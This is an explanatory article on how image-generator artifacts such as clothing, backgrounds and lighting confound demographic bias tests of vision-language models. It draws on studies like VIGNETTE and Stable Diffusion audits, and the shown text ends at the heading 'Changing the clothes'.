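# Generator artifacts in synthetic images used to test AI models for demographic bias

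## How bias tests with generated images work, and what a measured gap contains

A demographic bias test of a vision model checks whether the model's answers about people vary with their race, gender, age, religion or another such trait. The tester shows the model pictures of people, asks the same question about each, and compares the average answers between groups. Many recent tests replace photographs of real people with pictures from an image generator, an AI model that makes a picture from a text prompt. This lets the tester create a picture of almost any kind of person in almost any setting. But when the prompt names a different group, the generator usually changes something besides the person, such as the clothing, room or lighting, and the difference in answers may come from those changes.

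The tested model is the model whose bias the tester wants to measure, and the generator is the model that made the pictures. The demographic attribute is the property that the test sets out to vary. Other visual features are everything else in the picture, including clothing, background, lighting, pose, expression and image quality. A generator artifact is any feature that nobody requested and that comes from the generator's habits or errors, such as a hand with six fingers or a business suit that the prompt did not mention. The measured gap is the difference in the tested model's average answers between two demographic groups of pictures.

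### The tested model

Most models tested today are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text or with a score. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts that recur across their designs. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A language model processes the question and writes the answer. A fusion mechanism connects the two, so the numbers from the picture can influence each word of the answer.

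LLaVA, an open model family, uses a simple version of this design, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes. The picture first passes through the encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. A trained matrix then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes the image and word vectors in one sequence. The squares that cover a jacket or a kitchen wall enter the language model in the same way as those that cover a face. The model therefore has the whole scene in its input when it answers a question about the person, and anything it learned in training about jackets or kitchens can affect the answer.

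### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers mix random noise into real pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. If x is the clean picture and ε the noise, the mixture at noise level t is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t shrinks as the noise grows. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by running the steps on a compressed version of the picture and decoding it at the end. Their method became the basis of the Stable Diffusion generators.

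The prompt influences the image at every step. In Rombach and colleagues' design, it does this through cross-attention. Each position in the partly formed image produces a query, and each word of the prompt produces a key and a value. How well a position's query matches a word's key determines how much of that word's value is added to that position. The word "bear" therefore has the most influence where the bear is forming, though every word has some weight everywhere.

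FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, works somewhat differently. It uses joint attention, in which words and picture positions form one sequence and each can draw on all the others. According to *NanoFLUX* (2026), the main network has about 12 billion parameters, and joint attention gives a stronger and more consistent match between text and picture. Black Forest Labs published no technical description of the design, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed it from the source code. FLUX.1 was trained with a related method, rectified flow, in which the network predicts the straight-line direction from noise to picture. The reconstruction also shows that the prompt enters the network by a second route. Besides one vector for each word or part of a word, FLUX.1 computes a single vector for the whole prompt and feeds it in at every step. That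 vector has no location in the picture, so changing one demographic word can alter the processing of the entire scene.

Changing one word in a prompt can change much of the generated picture. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the random starting noise fixed and replaced "lemon cake" in a prompt with other cakes. The structure of the new pictures had hardly anything to do with the first one. Adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. The text already affects the first few generation steps, which settle the picture's composition. They used Imagen, a Google generator with cross-attention, so the size of the effect need not carry over to FLUX.1, but bias testing faces the same kind of problem. A tester wants a counterfactual pair, two pictures identical except for the demographic attribute, and swapping "Christian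 man" for "Sikh man" in a prompt does not by itself produce one.

### Why testers generate people

*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists demographic imbalances in several standard collections of real face photographs. In MS-Celeb-1M, over 75% of the people are men, and almost half come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. In IJB-A, only 7.8% of the faces have one of the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. McDuff and colleagues trained a generator on equal numbers of men and women from four regional groups and used its faces to search for failures in commercial face classifiers. They also warned that a generator may produce a man when the tester has requested a woman, so testers need to measure its errors before using it to measure another system.

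Privacy is the other long-standing objection. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, reviewed 27 image collections that researchers had used in fairness evaluations. Most were scraped from the internet or derived from such scrapes. The creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them, and only four mention any consent from the people shown. Xiang and colleagues then built a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid, at a median of twelve times the applicable minimum wage. This is a large achievement, but the collection is still too small for some purposes. Divided by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the images fall into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If a test also requires images of every group doing specific activities, such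 as cooking, programming and playing chess, most combinations will have no images.

A generator can make as many pictures as needed for such cells. For *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) made 46,848 pictures with the generator Stable Diffusion XL, partly because pictures from the internet may already be in the tested model's training data. They also argued that collected photographs introduce uncontrolled variables, while prompts largely control what a generator draws.

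Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* that photographs of real people differ in so many ways that an apparent bias could come from something other than the social attribute. They therefore generated counterfactual pairs, and *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more than 171,000 captioned images that vary race, gender and physical characteristics. The argument is a sound criticism of photographs, but it supports using generated images only to the extent that the generator keeps other visual features similar between groups.

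### VIGNETTE

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a very large scale in *VIGNETTE*. They compiled 167 identities from four earlier bias datasets, along eight dimensions: ability, age, gender, nationality, physical traits, race or ethnicity, religion and socioeconomic status. To these they added 75 visible activities, such as cooking, programming and playing chess. They generated the images with FLUX.1 after finding that existing photo collections of activities had many poor pictures and too few people from the groups they wanted. The prompt was "An *identity* engaged in *activity*, with their face visible."

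The identity slot also specifies a gender, as in "fat man" and "fat woman". Raj and colleagues included it to avoid a confound, since the generator might otherwise have produced different proportions of men and women for different groups. The template does not specify clothing, setting or lighting.

FLUX.1 produced 24,675 activity pictures in this way, one for each combination of identity, activity and gender, and about 330 plain portraits. The tested model receives the pictures in pairs. Raj and colleagues first tried to generate two people in one scene, but the generators mixed up identities, activities and objects, so they joined finished pictures side by side and lightly blurred the seam. As a result, each half of a test picture has its own background and lighting. Some pairs show two identities doing the same activity, others show one identity doing two different activities, and the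 largest group shows different identities doing different activities.

Pairing turns fewer than 25,000 pictures into more than 30 million test images, but the larger number overstates the amount of independent evidence. With 26 nationalities, there are 325 same-activity pairs for each activity and gender, and the one picture of a Greek man grilling, for example, appears in 25 of them. One of the stranger associations Raj and colleagues found is that tested models link Greeks with being bad at grilling. The benchmark contains only two pictures of a Greek person grilling, one of a man and one of a woman. If either picture has an odd pose or badly drawn tongs, the defect appears in every comparison that uses it.

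Raj and colleagues gave three open models, LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, four kinds of multiple-choice question. The first kind tests whether the model can tell who is doing what. In the second, the model judges who is struggling with the activity or who enjoys it. The third uses the plain portraits, and the model judges, for example, which of the two people is honest. In the fourth, the model makes a decision, such as which of two people shown cooking to hire as a cook.

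The basic score is the selection frequency. For identity i it is

S_i = (1/|A_i|) · Σ_a 100 · n_response(i, a) / n_option(i, a),

where n_option counts how often the identity was available as an answer in activity a, n_response counts how often the tested model chose it, and the sum runs over the set A_i of activities with that identity. An identity that the model chooses in 10 of 25 cooking pairs scores 40 for cooking, and the average over all activities gives S. The benchmark's other scores build on the same counts. One of them, PairComp, is the change in an identity's selection frequency when a particular second identity stands next to it. On the decision questions, the tested models chose "handsome" and "attractive" people more often and "fat" and "disfigured" people less often, and they preferred Hindus and Sikhs to Muslims and Taoists.

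Two annotators' marks on 1,200 of the single pictures give direct evidence that the pictures carry identity through much more than faces. The annotators marked the cues that had let them recognise the identity in each picture. They marked objects in the scene most often (889 and 905 times), then clothing (835 and 872). Skin tone had 742 and 768 mentions, background 500 and 532, and facial features only 417 and 439. These totals are useful as a rough ranking, but the marks are close to worthless for individual pictures because the annotators agreed about clothing in only 58% of cases, which is what two people would reach by ticking the box at random at those rates.

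The annotators also looked for ambiguous or confounding features and found some in about a fifth of the pictures. But checking pictures one at a time cannot reveal an imbalance between groups. For example, a suit on a man at a desk is a problem only if men of one group wear suits more often than men of another. Raj and colleagues deliberately let such features vary, arguing that tight control would make the images less realistic, and compared some results with those from a second generator and from real photographs. They describe fully separating generator artifacts from model responses as an open challenge.

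The wording of the answer options can also produce a gap. In the main experiments, the options name the identities, so a tested model can favour a name without using the image. Raj and colleagues repeated the hiring questions on a sample with "the left person" and "the right person" as the options. The selection frequency hardly changed for many identities, but it changed greatly or reversed for several. Either the names had driven those choices or the models had trouble telling left from right, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

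### What the measured gap contains

The tester changes only one word of the prompt, but that word affects both the person's demographic appearance, D, and the rest of the scene, Z. The tested model responds to both, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks. A confound is a visual feature that changes together with the demographic attribute and also affects the tested model's answer. A garden that appears more often behind one group is not a confound if the model's answers do not depend on gardens, and neither is a suit that raises the score if both groups wear suits equally often, though it adds some noise.

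A simple additive model makes this exact. Let D be 1 for pictures of one group and 0 for the other, and let Z be 1 if the person wears a suit and 0 otherwise. Suppose that

answer = α + βD + γZ + random error.

Here β is the tested model's response to demographic appearance and γ its response to a suit. If the generator puts suits on a share p₁ of the first group and p₀ of the second, the first group's average answer is α + β + γp₁ and the second group's is α + γp₀. Subtracting gives

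measured gap = β + γ(p₁ − p₀).

An invented example shows how the second term can make up the whole gap. Suppose that 70% of one group's pictures show a suit, compared with 40% of the other's. Suppose also that the tested model gives a person without a suit a hiring score of 50, adds 10 points for a suit, and is unaffected by faces. The first group then averages 57 and the second 54, a gap of 3 points, even though both groups average 60 among people in suits and 50 among people without. A tester who looks only at the overall averages will report a preference for the first group.

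The same arithmetic applies to side-by-side pairs. With those suit rates and independent clothing for the two people, only the first group's member wears a suit in 42% of pairs, and only the second's does in 12%. If the tested model picks the person in the suit 60% of the time when only one person wears one, and otherwise picks either person with equal probability, it will pick the first group's member in 53% of pairs and the second's in 47%, again without responding to faces.

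The second term, γ(p₁ − p₀), is the imbalance in suits that the generator creates, p₁ − p₀, multiplied by the tested model's response to suits, γ. If either factor is zero, the term is zero. Because the factors are multiplied, the 3 points can't be split into a share due to the generator and a share due to the tested model.

The product depends on both the tested model and the generator. A second model that adds 20 points for a suit will show a gap of 6 points on the same pictures, even though faces don't affect its scores either. If a second generator puts 55% of each group in suits, the gap will be zero for both models. The product can also hide a bias. If the first model had a real penalty of 3 points against the first group's faces, β would be −3, the two terms would cancel, and the test would show no gap.

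With many visual features, the second term becomes a sum of products, one for each feature, and no single feature has to be conspicuous. Six features that each move the answer by 5 points and differ in frequency by 10 percentage points between the groups also add up to 3 points if they all move it in the same direction. When the answer options name the groups, the model's response to those names adds another term.

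Generating more pictures from the same prompts does not remove the confounding. A larger sample reduces random error, but the estimate still converges on β + γ(p₁ − p₀) rather than β alone. Raj and colleagues use Fisher's exact test to identify statistically significant results. It checks whether a difference in counts is too large to be chance, but does not distinguish a confounded gap from a real response to race or religion.

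A preference for suits, γ, is still the tested model's own behaviour, and it would hurt any group that wears suits less often. But the harm to real job applicants would depend on how often real applicants wear suits, and the generator's frequencies are not an estimate of that. A measured gap can therefore misstate the size or direction of even this indirect unfairness.

Social scientists found the same problem in surveys. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses experiments in which respondents read about either "a democracy" or a country that is "not a democracy" and say whether they would support attacking it. The label also changes what respondents believe about the country's location, so randomly assigning it does not isolate the effect of democracy. Isolating that effect requires the label to influence answers only through the belief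 of interest. Otherwise, the measured effect need not be related to the one the researcher wants. The paper reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them. An advantage of image tests is that researchers can see the generator's assumptions in the pictures, for example by counting suits, whereas they have to ask survey respondents extra questions to learn what they assumed.

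Real photographs show that the second term can be large. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) studied more than 9,000 protest photographs that people had rated for violence. Night scenes were rated more violent, but they also contained more fire, smoke, confrontation and police. Adjusting statistically for the other contents of each picture cut the estimated effect of night by more than half. If the adjustment caught the features that matter, most of the raw difference came from what tends to happen at night rather than from darkness itself.

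The clean split into two terms depends on the additive model, in which a suit adds the same number of points for both groups. Suppose instead that a suit adds 20 points for the first group and 10 for the second, still with no difference between people without suits. At the same suit rates, the gap is 0.7 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 10 points. The tested model's response to appearance now varies with clothing, from zero without suits to 10 points with them. How the gap divides therefore depends on the suit rate chosen for the comparison. With both groups at the second group's rate of 40%, appearance accounts for 4 points and the imbalance in suits for 6. At the first group's rate of 70%, appearance accounts for 7 and the imbalance for 3. Both divisions are correct, so a tester has to state which mix of clothing the comparison assumes. Both also require overlap, meaning that each group appears both with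 and without suits. If the generator never draws one group in a suit, the images cannot show how the tested model would score that group in one.

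## How generators tie clothing, background and lighting to demographic words

A prompt such as "a Sikh man cooking" specifies only a person and an activity. The generator fills in the room, clothes, lighting and facial expression from patterns in its training pictures and their captions. If pictures captioned "Sikh" tend to show certain clothes or settings, the word makes those more likely in the output. How often each group appears in a suit therefore depends on the generator.

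Generators also reproduce general visual characteristics of their training images, even when trained without captions. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained three generators without captions, each on a different large collection of web images. They then trained a classifier to identify which collection each generated image came from. It was correct 77.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and a similar classifier reached 82.0% on the original images. The experiment shows that much of what distinguishes a collection carries over into generated images, though it did not involve demographic groups.

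A setting called guidance can strengthen the associations further. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the generator combines them as

guided prediction = s(prompt) + w · [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)],

where s is the network's prediction and w is the guidance strength. The bracket contains whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general. For a Sikh man, that includes a turban, but also any background or lighting that is common in training pictures of Sikhs. A larger w exaggerates all of these together.

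Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, which appeared behind it in 90% of the training pictures in one experiment. With the same trained network, weak guidance and few steps produced the matching colour less often than it appeared in the training pictures, and strong guidance produced it more often. Roos and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. The share of men varied between 94.9% and 98.7%. Two testers using the same generator and prompts can therefore get different imbalances if their settings differ. FLUX.1, the generator behind VIGNETTE, was trained to imitate guided predictions, so the same concern probably applies to it, but Roos and colleagues did not test it.

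### Objects that the prompt leaves out

The most detailed measurements come from *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), which tested generators that are now several versions old. Wu and colleagues took captions containing "person" or "people" from four image collections (GCC, COCO, TextCaps and Flickr30k) and made two copies of each, one about women and one about men. They also had ChatGPT write sentences about people in various professions, then made copies with "female" or "male" before the profession. This gave them almost 73,000 triplets of prompts, which they ran through Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. All three prompts in a triplet used the same seed (the number that determines the starting noise). Object-detection software then listed what each picture contained.

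For each object o, they calculated a bias score,

BS(o) = C_m(o) / [C_m(o) + (N_m/N_f) · C_f(o)],

where C_m(o) and C_f(o) count how often the object appeared in pictures from the masculine and feminine prompts, and N_m and N_f are the numbers of those prompts. The two numbers are equal here, so the score is simply the share of the object's appearances that came from masculine prompts. A score of 0.5 means balance, and 1 means that the object appeared only with men.

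Clothing had some of the most lopsided scores. With the Flickr30k captions and Stable Diffusion 2.0, suspenders, fedoras and bow ties scored 1, while shawls scored 0.02 and veils 0. Food and companions differed too. Salad scored 0.22, meaning it appeared about 3.5 times as often with women. Children scored 0.31 and skateboarders 0.89.

Backgrounds also varied by gender, though less predictably. With the GCC captions, stone buildings scored 1 and tennis courts 0.63, while backdrops scored 0.15 and dirt fields 0.17. With TextCaps, fields and buildings leaned towards men, and parks, carpets and stores towards women. A list of gendered backgrounds from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

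The software made mistakes. For example, "cocktail dress" scored 1 in the TextCaps pictures, which would mean that only men wore cocktail dresses. This is almost certainly a labelling error. Wu and colleagues warn that the software may detect some objects less reliably when they appear with one gender.

A score near 0 or 1 may also matter little in a bias test, because it does not reflect how common the object is. For Flickr30k, Wu and colleagues used 16,507 prompts and kept any object that appeared at least 20 times with one gender. An object that appeared in 20 pictures of men and none of women would score 1, but the difference in frequency, p₁ − p₀, would be only about 0.1 percentage points.

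To find out which objects depend on gender, Wu and colleagues sorted them by whether the prompt named the object and whether at least 70% of the object's area lay where a word in the prompt had received strong cross-attention. Cross-attention is the mechanism that carries the prompt's influence to each part of the picture. The two criteria gave four groups, and nouns in the prompt that the software never found in the picture formed a fifth.

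| Group | In the prompt? | Under a word's strong attention? | Typical members | Significant difference between women and men? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | Guitar, umbrella | Only in COCO |
| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | Shirt, microphone | In all five sets |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | Park, church | Only in COCO, with version 1.4 |
| Implicitly independent | No | No | Tree, crowd | In all five sets |
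| Hidden | Yes | Not found in picture | Day, game | In none |

The objects that the prompts did not name differed by gender in every set and every version, even in GCC, which has only 418 triplets. Objects that the prompts named differed by gender only in COCO. COCO makes up 70% of all the triplets, and a larger sample makes smaller differences detectable, so the test may have missed differences in the other sets. Any missed differences are probably small, because Flickr30k, the second-largest set, showed no sign of a difference.

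### Why a fixed seed does not fix the scene

The three pictures in each triplet shared a seed, so they started from identical noise, but objects the prompts didn't name still differed. The prompt affects every denoising step, so the pictures already differ after the first one. In the second step, both the picture and the prompt differ, and the differences between the pictures can keep growing. This is why the cake pictures by Hertz and colleagues differed so much despite starting from identical noise.

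In the GCC pictures, 36% to 43% of the pixels were in regions that changed noticeably when "person" in the prompt became "woman" or "man". Some of those pixels depict the person, whom the tester meant to change, but the changes in objects show that the rest of the scene changed too.

Using the same seed for two pictures removes some accidental differences between them, which makes comparisons less noisy, but it can't remove systematic differences. If the word "woman" makes flowers more likely from most starting points, that tendency will still appear across a thousand shared seeds. Wu and colleagues tested a thousand seeds with one caption about a person watching falling balloons, and the mix of objects still differed between pictures of men and women by far more than chance would explain.

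On nearly every measure, pictures generated from neutral prompts were closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women, and the objects in them followed the same pattern. A picture of "a person" is therefore not a neutral starting point either. Editing a finished picture keeps more of the original scene, but image editors also change things that nobody requested.

### What naming the clothes and setting achieves

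Since named objects differed so little, Wu and colleagues advise users to name more of them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had already tested this with clothing in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023). They prompted CogView2, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures of a man or a woman in 16 everyday situations, such as sitting at a table or riding a bike. Some prompts did not mention clothes, and others requested one of 15 items, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard." Three crowd workers checked each picture for the item, and the majority decided whether it was present.

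The differences below are the share of women with the item minus the share of men, in percentage points.

| Item | Stable Diffusion, not named | Stable Diffusion, named | DALL-E 2, not named | DALL-E 2, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | −14 | −1 | −19 | −3 |
| Jacket | −8 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Jeans | −9 | −1 | +10 | −3 |
| Suit | −16 | −16 | −4 | −1 |
| Tie | −7 | −35 | −1 | −6 |
| Dress | +9 | +64 | +4 | +88 |

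Naming a shirt, a jacket or jeans almost removed the difference. Naming a tie or a dress made it larger, because the generators usually drew the item for one gender and often left it out for the other. Stable Diffusion drew the requested dress on 91% of women but 28% of men. Each rate comes from 80 pictures, so differences of a few points may be chance. Even the opposite results for jeans are weak evidence that the two generators differ. The differences for named ties in Stable Diffusion and named dresses in both generators are far too large to be chance.

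These are direct measurements of p₁ − p₀, the imbalance that turns a tested model's preference for certain clothes into a measured gap. If a tested model favored ties, requesting ties for everyone from this version of Stable Diffusion would have made the confounding about five times as large. Requesting shirts for everyone would have nearly eliminated the confounding from shirts.

The results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, whose captions mostly described real photographs and so probably contained few requests as unusual as a man in a dress. Zhang and colleagues requested every item for both genders. Naming an item seems to work when the generator has learned to combine it with both genders, and to fail when one combination was rare in training.

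The evidence on settings is thinner. Places named in the prompt, such as parks and churches, appeared about equally often with men and women in most of Wu and colleagues' sets, but the software found named objects of this kind in only 3% to 10% of the pictures. Naming a park also does not determine what appears in it, and the backgrounds included unnamed objects such as trees and crowds.

Even when a requested item appears in the image, it may look different from one group to another. Wu and colleagues did not compare colour or shape, so their analysis would miss a shirt that was crisp and white on one group and faded on another. A prompt also cannot list everything in a picture. In the GCC pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the software detected 155 kinds of explicitly guided object and 1,059 kinds of implicitly guided object.

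Long prompts can cause their own errors. With VIGNETTE's short template, one annotator found the requested identity in 1,084 of 1,200 FLUX.1 pictures and the other in 1,103, and both found the requested activity slightly more often. But *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that described two people in a situation, and FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL often left out the demographic and contextual details. Adding clothes and a room to a FLUX.1 prompt may therefore make the rest of the picture less accurate.

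### Race, nationality and religion in current generators

The 2023 audits covered only men and women. Evidence on other attributes is more recent but mostly less precise. Park and colleagues tested four newer generators, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each described two people without saying which one had a particular trait. They then grouped the visual cues that recurred in the resulting photographs, storyboards and comics.

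The generators used simple symbols to mark religion, giving a Christian a cross, a Jewish person a kippah, and a Mormon a white shirt and tie. They repeatedly gave a North Korean defector worn-out clothing or military-looking elements. When prompts were in Korean, some pictures had Western backgrounds and others had overly traditional East Asian imagery, so the language of the prompt can also affect the setting.

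The shirt and tie are a particular problem for a bias test because they are also business clothes, whereas a cross mainly identifies the person's religion. VIGNETTE includes Mormons among its religious groups and includes questions about whom to hire. If FLUX.1 also shows them in a shirt and tie, the formal clothing could raise their hiring scores regardless of religion. Park and colleagues showed that these associations survive in current generators, but they did not count how often each cue appeared, so their work does not give values for p₁ − p₀.

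*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) studied nationality with a design close to VIGNETTE's. It combined 16 countries with ten activities in prompts such as "A person from India hiking", and looked for exoticised depictions, which make people seem foreign or unusual. The paper's examples of Indian men and women doing various activities without exoticism come from Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator. If larger samples confirm this, the scenery that a nationality word adds can depend on who built the generator.

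VIGNETTE has some of the same associations. Raj and colleagues report that keffiyehs often appeared on Muslims. Across all eight dimensions, their annotators relied on clothing and objects more than on faces. But 54 of the 167 identities fall under socioeconomic status, which includes firefighters, chefs and clowns. People recognise a firefighter by the uniform, so the totals don't measure how much clothing reveals about race or nationality. The annotators also had the prompt, so they knew which identity to look for. Their agreement was no better than chance for objects (60%), background (52%) and facial features (53%), as it was for clothing.

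The evidence is weakest for race, because recent studies mostly count who appears when the prompt does not specify a race. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a typical example, examined 8,000 images that four versions of Stable Diffusion generated from prompts about occupations. The share of people who looked white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium. This is a reason not to assume that newer generators have weaker associations, but it does not show what else changes in the image when a tester replaces "white" with "Black" in a prompt.

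The same paper reports that the share of men became more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of that share across five wordings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. Much of this increase may be noise, because each wording had only 20 pictures. With so few pictures, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when men and women are equally common, and less when one gender dominates. Version 3 Medium was the less skewed of the two, so chance would produce more variation in its results.

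### Lighting, expression and image quality

Lighting is hard to separate from skin tone. The brightness of a face in a picture is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share the skin reflects, so a face can look darker because the skin is darker or because the room is dimmer. VIGNETTE's identities include "dark-skinned" and "pale-skinned" people, and a generator could partly match those descriptions by changing the lighting.

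Overall brightness can distinguish sets of pictures. When Zeng and colleagues reduced each image to its average colour, a classifier still identified which of three collections it came from 48.5% of the time, mainly because one collection was much darker than the other two. None of the demographic audits above measured lighting by group, so the size of this confound is unknown. A simple first step would be to mask out the people and compare background brightness across groups.

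There is slightly more evidence about facial expression. Wu and colleagues found that smiles appeared more often with women. Park and colleagues describe a picture in which an older adult looks frustrated while using a mobile app. The prompt didn't specify which of two people was having difficulty, so the picture does not show that a plain prompt for an old man with a phone would produce a frown. Differences in expression would matter for VIGNETTE's questions about struggle and enjoyment, because a frown is good evidence of struggle and a smile is good evidence of enjoyment. If the generator made older people frown more often, a tested model that read faces correctly would appear biased against them.

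Image quality can differ between groups even when the content is the same. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues generated faces for eight combinations of sex and ethnicity with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (December 2022) and Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned model. They ran three surveys with 85 participants each, and participants rated images of majority groups higher in quality. A model tested on such images may respond to blur or distorted features as well as to the person. The study covers only faces from older generators, so it doesn't show whether the same gap exists in FLUX.1 pictures of people cooking or playing chess.

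Rosenberg and colleagues also found that prompts naming a group, such as "an Indian man", produced faces that looked much alike. They switched to personal names to get more variety, and the generators treated the names as signs of ethnicity and sex. Similar faces are a problem for a bias test even if each one is flawless, because fifty pictures of nearly the same man provide much less evidence about a group than fifty pictures of different men. If that face looks stern or tired, the effect will also appear in all fifty pictures.

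## How much the tested model reacts to features other than the person

The imbalances that a generator creates in clothing, rooms and lighting affect the measured gap only if the tested model's answers depend on those features. VIGNETTE offers only a hint about whether they do. Raj and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a picture of a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens, asked whom to hire as a chef, and mapped how strongly the model attended to each part of the picture. It attended more to the man's face and body than to the woman's. The map does not show whether the answer would have changed if that region had looked different, and Raj and colleagues say that attention maps do not establish which visual cues drive the answers. Changing the picture and asking again would test this more directly.

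### Masking objects and blurring backgrounds

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, did this with real photographs from four collections used to measure gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They excluded photographs of several people, which left 4,724 to 28,785 per collection.

The first check was whether men and women appear in different surroundings. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a photograph predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Another, given the photograph with the person blacked out, was correct 58% to 66% of the time. Brightness alone was almost useless for predicting gender in three of the four collections.

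Next, they altered the photographs at three strengths. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, leaving people visible, or blurred the background with a radius of 10, 25 or 40. They also shifted the colours and the brightness. They used simple filters because an AI image editor could have introduced its own biases. Human viewers of the most heavily altered pictures still agreed with the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

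Six vision-language models answered 81 questions about each person's personality, skills and suitable jobs with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The gender gap was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap by 20% on average. Weak blurring changed mPLUG-Owl3's gap by 175% on COCO-gender. Colour shifts usually had smaller effects, and adjusting the brightness changed the gap by less than 10%.

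The percentages are large partly because the original gaps were small. The 175% change was from 0.92 to 2.53 percentage points. No original gap reached 4 points, and no alteration changed a gap by much more than 2 points. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model output "yes" more often for women.

| Model and collection | Original | 10% of objects masked | 30% masked | Weak blur | Strong blur |
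|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −1.48 | −1.76 | −3.01 | −3.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −1.19 | −0.98 | −2.53 | −2.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | −3.69 | −3.22 | −2.52 | −3.88 | −4.05 |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.81 |
| EAGLE, PHASE | 3.03 | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.30 |

In 19 combinations of model and collection, the original gap was at least half a point. The heaviest masking shrank the gap in 14 of these, as expected if objects had contributed to it. The heaviest blurring widened it in 13. Perhaps the backgrounds had been offsetting part of the gap, or perhaps the models relied more on the person once the background carried less information. No alteration reversed any of these gaps. But each figure combines 81 quite different questions, so larger gaps on single questions may have cancelled out.

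Some of the change in the gaps may be noise, or a reaction to the black patches and blur themselves. On FACET, weak blurring cut mPLUG-Owl3's gap from 0.72 to 0.26 points, while strong blurring raised it to 1.10. Hirota and colleagues stress that masking moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased on FACET, but its original gap of 0.65 points was nearly tied with those of two other models (0.68 and 0.72), which makes the change in rank less striking.

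A second test used five models of the CLIP type, which score how well a picture matches a phrase. For phrases such as "a photo of a doctor", it measured how far the mix of men and women in the 1,000 best-matching photographs departed from half and half. Masking objects changed this bias score by up to 25%, and blurring changed it by up to 51%. In one model's search for "an unkind person", weak blurring replaced nine of the top ten photographs.

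Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing the sensitivity to such changes next to every bias score. This is sensible, but a percentage is a poor way to express it. In their example, they consider a model with a gap of 5 points and a sensitivity of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 3 points and a sensitivity of 50%. Yet the second model's gap would range from 1.5 to 4.5 points and the first's from 4.5 to 5.5, so the second's would be at most as large as the first's.

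These results show that the tested models respond to objects and backgrounds, and models of the same kind are tested on generated images. Because all the photographs are real, the results don't show how unevenly a generator distributes these features, and the sizes of the effects may differ in generated images. In the gap formula, masking objects removes part of γ(p₁ − p₀), so the change in the gap depends on the imbalance in the image set as well as on the model. Masking could change the gap more if a generator links objects to groups more strongly than the real photographs do. In a perfectly balanced set, it should barely change the gap, even for a model that responds strongly to objects. The results also don't mean that the models ignore the person, since *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026)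 still found disparities when only faces were edited.

### Changing the clothes

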